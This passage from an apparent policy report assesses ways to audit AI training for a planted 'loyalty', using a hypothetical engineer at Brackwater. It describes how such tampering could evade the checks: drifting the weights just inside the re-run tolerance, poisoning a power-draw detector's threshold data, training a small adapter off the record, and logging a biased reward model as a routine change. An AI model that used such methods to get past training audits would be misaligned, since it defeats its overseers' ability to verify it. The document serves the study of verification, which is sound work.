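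Developers can make training exactly repeatable by fixing the order of every operation, but this slows training down. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any training step on ordinary hardware, even an Apple laptop, and get an identical result. They released a checkpoint for every 100 steps and computed a fingerprint at each step. The method cost about five times as much as optimised training.

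Xia and colleagues' approach takes less computation, but the auditor must have the same type of chip and the same software as the developer. They exactly repeated 2,100 steps of adapter training on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Making the training repeatable slowed it by 13% to 50% for a 7-billion-weight model, depending on the length of the text.

Neither project covers reinforcement learning, in which the model's attempts, called rollouts, involve chance. If Brackwater saved its rollouts, an auditor could score them again with the reward model and repeat the resulting weight update. She would also need to check that the recorded checkpoint could have produced those rollouts.

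If exact re-running is impossible, the auditor has to accept results that are close enough. Choi and colleagues compare the gap between the two results with the distance the weights moved during the segment. If W₀ is the starting checkpoint, W₁ the developer's result and Ŵ₁ the auditor's, the error is

$$\frac{\lVert \hat W_1-W_1\rVert}{\tfrac12\left(\lVert \hat W_1-W_0\rVert+\lVert W_1-W_0\rVert\right)}.$$

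The right limit depends on the hardware and the length of the segment. Suppose honest re-runs at Brackwater differ by up to 2% of the weights' normal movement in a segment, so the auditor accepts any difference below that. The engineer could then shift the weights by nearly 2% in each segment without failing the check. If he shifted them in the same direction in all 1,000 segments, and ordinary training undid none of it, the total shift would be nearly the normal movement of 20 segments. The record of every segment would be false, and the auditor would not detect it even by re-running them all.

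A small change could therefore fit inside the tolerance, which is why Xia and colleagues insist on exact matches. It is unclear whether a working loyalty would fit, since none of these studies planted one. *OVIG* compares the gradients, the corrections computed at each step, instead of only the distance between the final weights. An auditor might also add up the discrepancies from many segments, since a steady push in one direction would accumulate while random rounding errors would mostly cancel out.

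### Comparing declared and actual computing use

Besides re-running declared training to test it, outsiders can use compute accounting to look for training the developer hasn't declared. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes adding up the work that outsiders have verified and comparing it with the most the developer's chips could have done. If little capacity is left over, the chips could not also have done a large secret run. But the totals are imprecise. Developers often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run declared at 10^25 operations might have used 1.5 × 10^25.

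The developer could also own chips that nobody knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats undeclared work on known chips and work on unknown chips as separate problems, and a meter can help only with known chips.

For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one chip. A detector that had learned only from recordings of idling and answering queries flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. However, the test used a model with only 168 million weights, and an operator could corrupt the recordings the detector learned from. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold hid one kind of training completely and caused no false alarms that might have warned the inspector.

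*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found, using simulated data, that a single power meter for a whole data centre would detect at least 96% of large training runs if the operator didn't try to hide them. The best way it found to evade the meter would require roughly two to four times as much computing power to train an equally good model.

These methods could expose an executive who trained a clean decoy model for the auditors and a loyal one for customers, since the second full run would need a lot of unexplained computing power. They wouldn't expose the engineer's adapter. Training it on 10 million tokens would take about 4 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of what Brackwater-1 needed, and he did it on his own machine. Shavit explicitly excludes small-scale training from his monitoring scheme. Brackwater also does declared training, which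 Kimpson's detector wasn't designed to distinguish from undeclared training.

### Mathematical proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a developer carried out a training step correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The developer translates the step into a huge set of equations and proves that it knows numbers that satisfy all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly. They don't have to trust the developer or a chip maker, only that the cryptography is sound and that the equations describe the right calculation.

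The difficulty is that the proof takes so long to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) report in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that proving one step of adapter training takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion weights, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At 249 seconds per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one chip. If the same ratio held for a two-month full training run, the proof would take more than 160 years on the same hardware.

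*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a more modest proof. The developer commits to a fingerprint of the finished model, the auditor chooses some text, and the developer proves how well that model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion weights, the operations the researchers measured took 131 seconds to prove. An auditor could use this method to compare how likely Brackwater-1 is to recommend Orsel or a competitor and be sure that nobody had swapped the model, but she would learn nothing about how Brackwater had trained it.

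| Method | Largest model tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Memory and data-order tests | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of training |
| Exact re-running on matching hardware | 14 billion weights, adapter training only | Training 13–50% slower at 7 billion weights, plus the re-runs |
| Exact re-running on many kinds of hardware | 1.6 billion weights | About 5 times optimised training, plus the re-runs |
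| Proof of every training step | 13 billion weights, adapter training only | About 1,000 times the training |

For now, a mandate could reasonably require chained logs and fingerprints from every developer it covers, and exact re-running for short, sensitive stages such as the last fine-tuning before release. Requiring proofs of training would be premature.

### Work off the record, and tampering on it

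Suppose the engineer alters the reward model to give a bonus to answers that favour Orsel, and logs the change as an adjustment for helpfulness. Brackwater fingerprints the altered reward model and trains with it. The chain is unbroken and every re-run matches exactly, but the model is loyal to Orsel. Xia and colleagues say their system cannot detect harmful data that a developer records honestly. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit establishes what a model learned from but doesn't remove its biases. The auditor therefore still has to score matched answers and examine the RL environments. The technical checks let her confirm that she is testing the files Brackwater used.

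An adapter trained elsewhere causes a similar problem. Even if the engineer logs the merge and hands over the adapter, the auditor can't see how he trained it. A mandate could forbid developers from merging any component that lacks its own training record. For a borrowed base model, Brackwater would need the supplier's record, or its own records would begin with weights that nobody could account for.

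Some decisions leave no written record. An executive might tell a team in a corridor to stop testing the model on questions about Orsel. An auditor would learn about that only if somebody told her.

### What whistleblowers and penalties add

Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company, as a warning about executives with too little oversight. A former laboratory worker there complained in 2015 to federal regulators, who inspected the laboratory soon afterwards. Someone in a similar position at Brackwater could tell an auditor which log entry to question, and that would help far more than ten random re-runs.

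Existing protection for such people has gaps. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the act. California's SB 53 protects employees who work on managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of that law. An engineer who noticed a strange bonus for Orsel might not qualify under either law, because a hidden loyalty isn't clearly a violation or a catastrophic risk. A record-keeping mandate would help, since a false log entry would be a violation that staff could report.

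A law against knowingly falsifying edit logs could also make it easier to prosecute people who subvert a model, because prosecutors would not have to prove what the model was loyal to. Banerjee and Aarne expect US prosecutors to use the Economic Espionage Act if a foreign government is involved and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act otherwise. But as far as they know, no court has decided whether the second law covers employees who subvert a model using access their employer gave them, as Brackwater's engineer did. The new offence would be similar to one Congress created after the Enron scandal, which made falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

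Penalties deter people only if there is a reasonable chance of being caught. If a spot check has a 1% chance of exposing a forgery, the penalty must be more than 100 times the gain for the forger to lose on average. If five colleagues also know about the forgery, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of exposure rises to about 42%, and a penalty of two and a half times the gain is enough.

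An engineer who acts alone has no colleagues who know what he did. Requiring several signatures for each change makes it harder for him to act, because he has to recruit or deceive the other signers, and any of them might later talk. Penalties would do less to deter a foreign agent who planned to leave the country before anyone examined the log.
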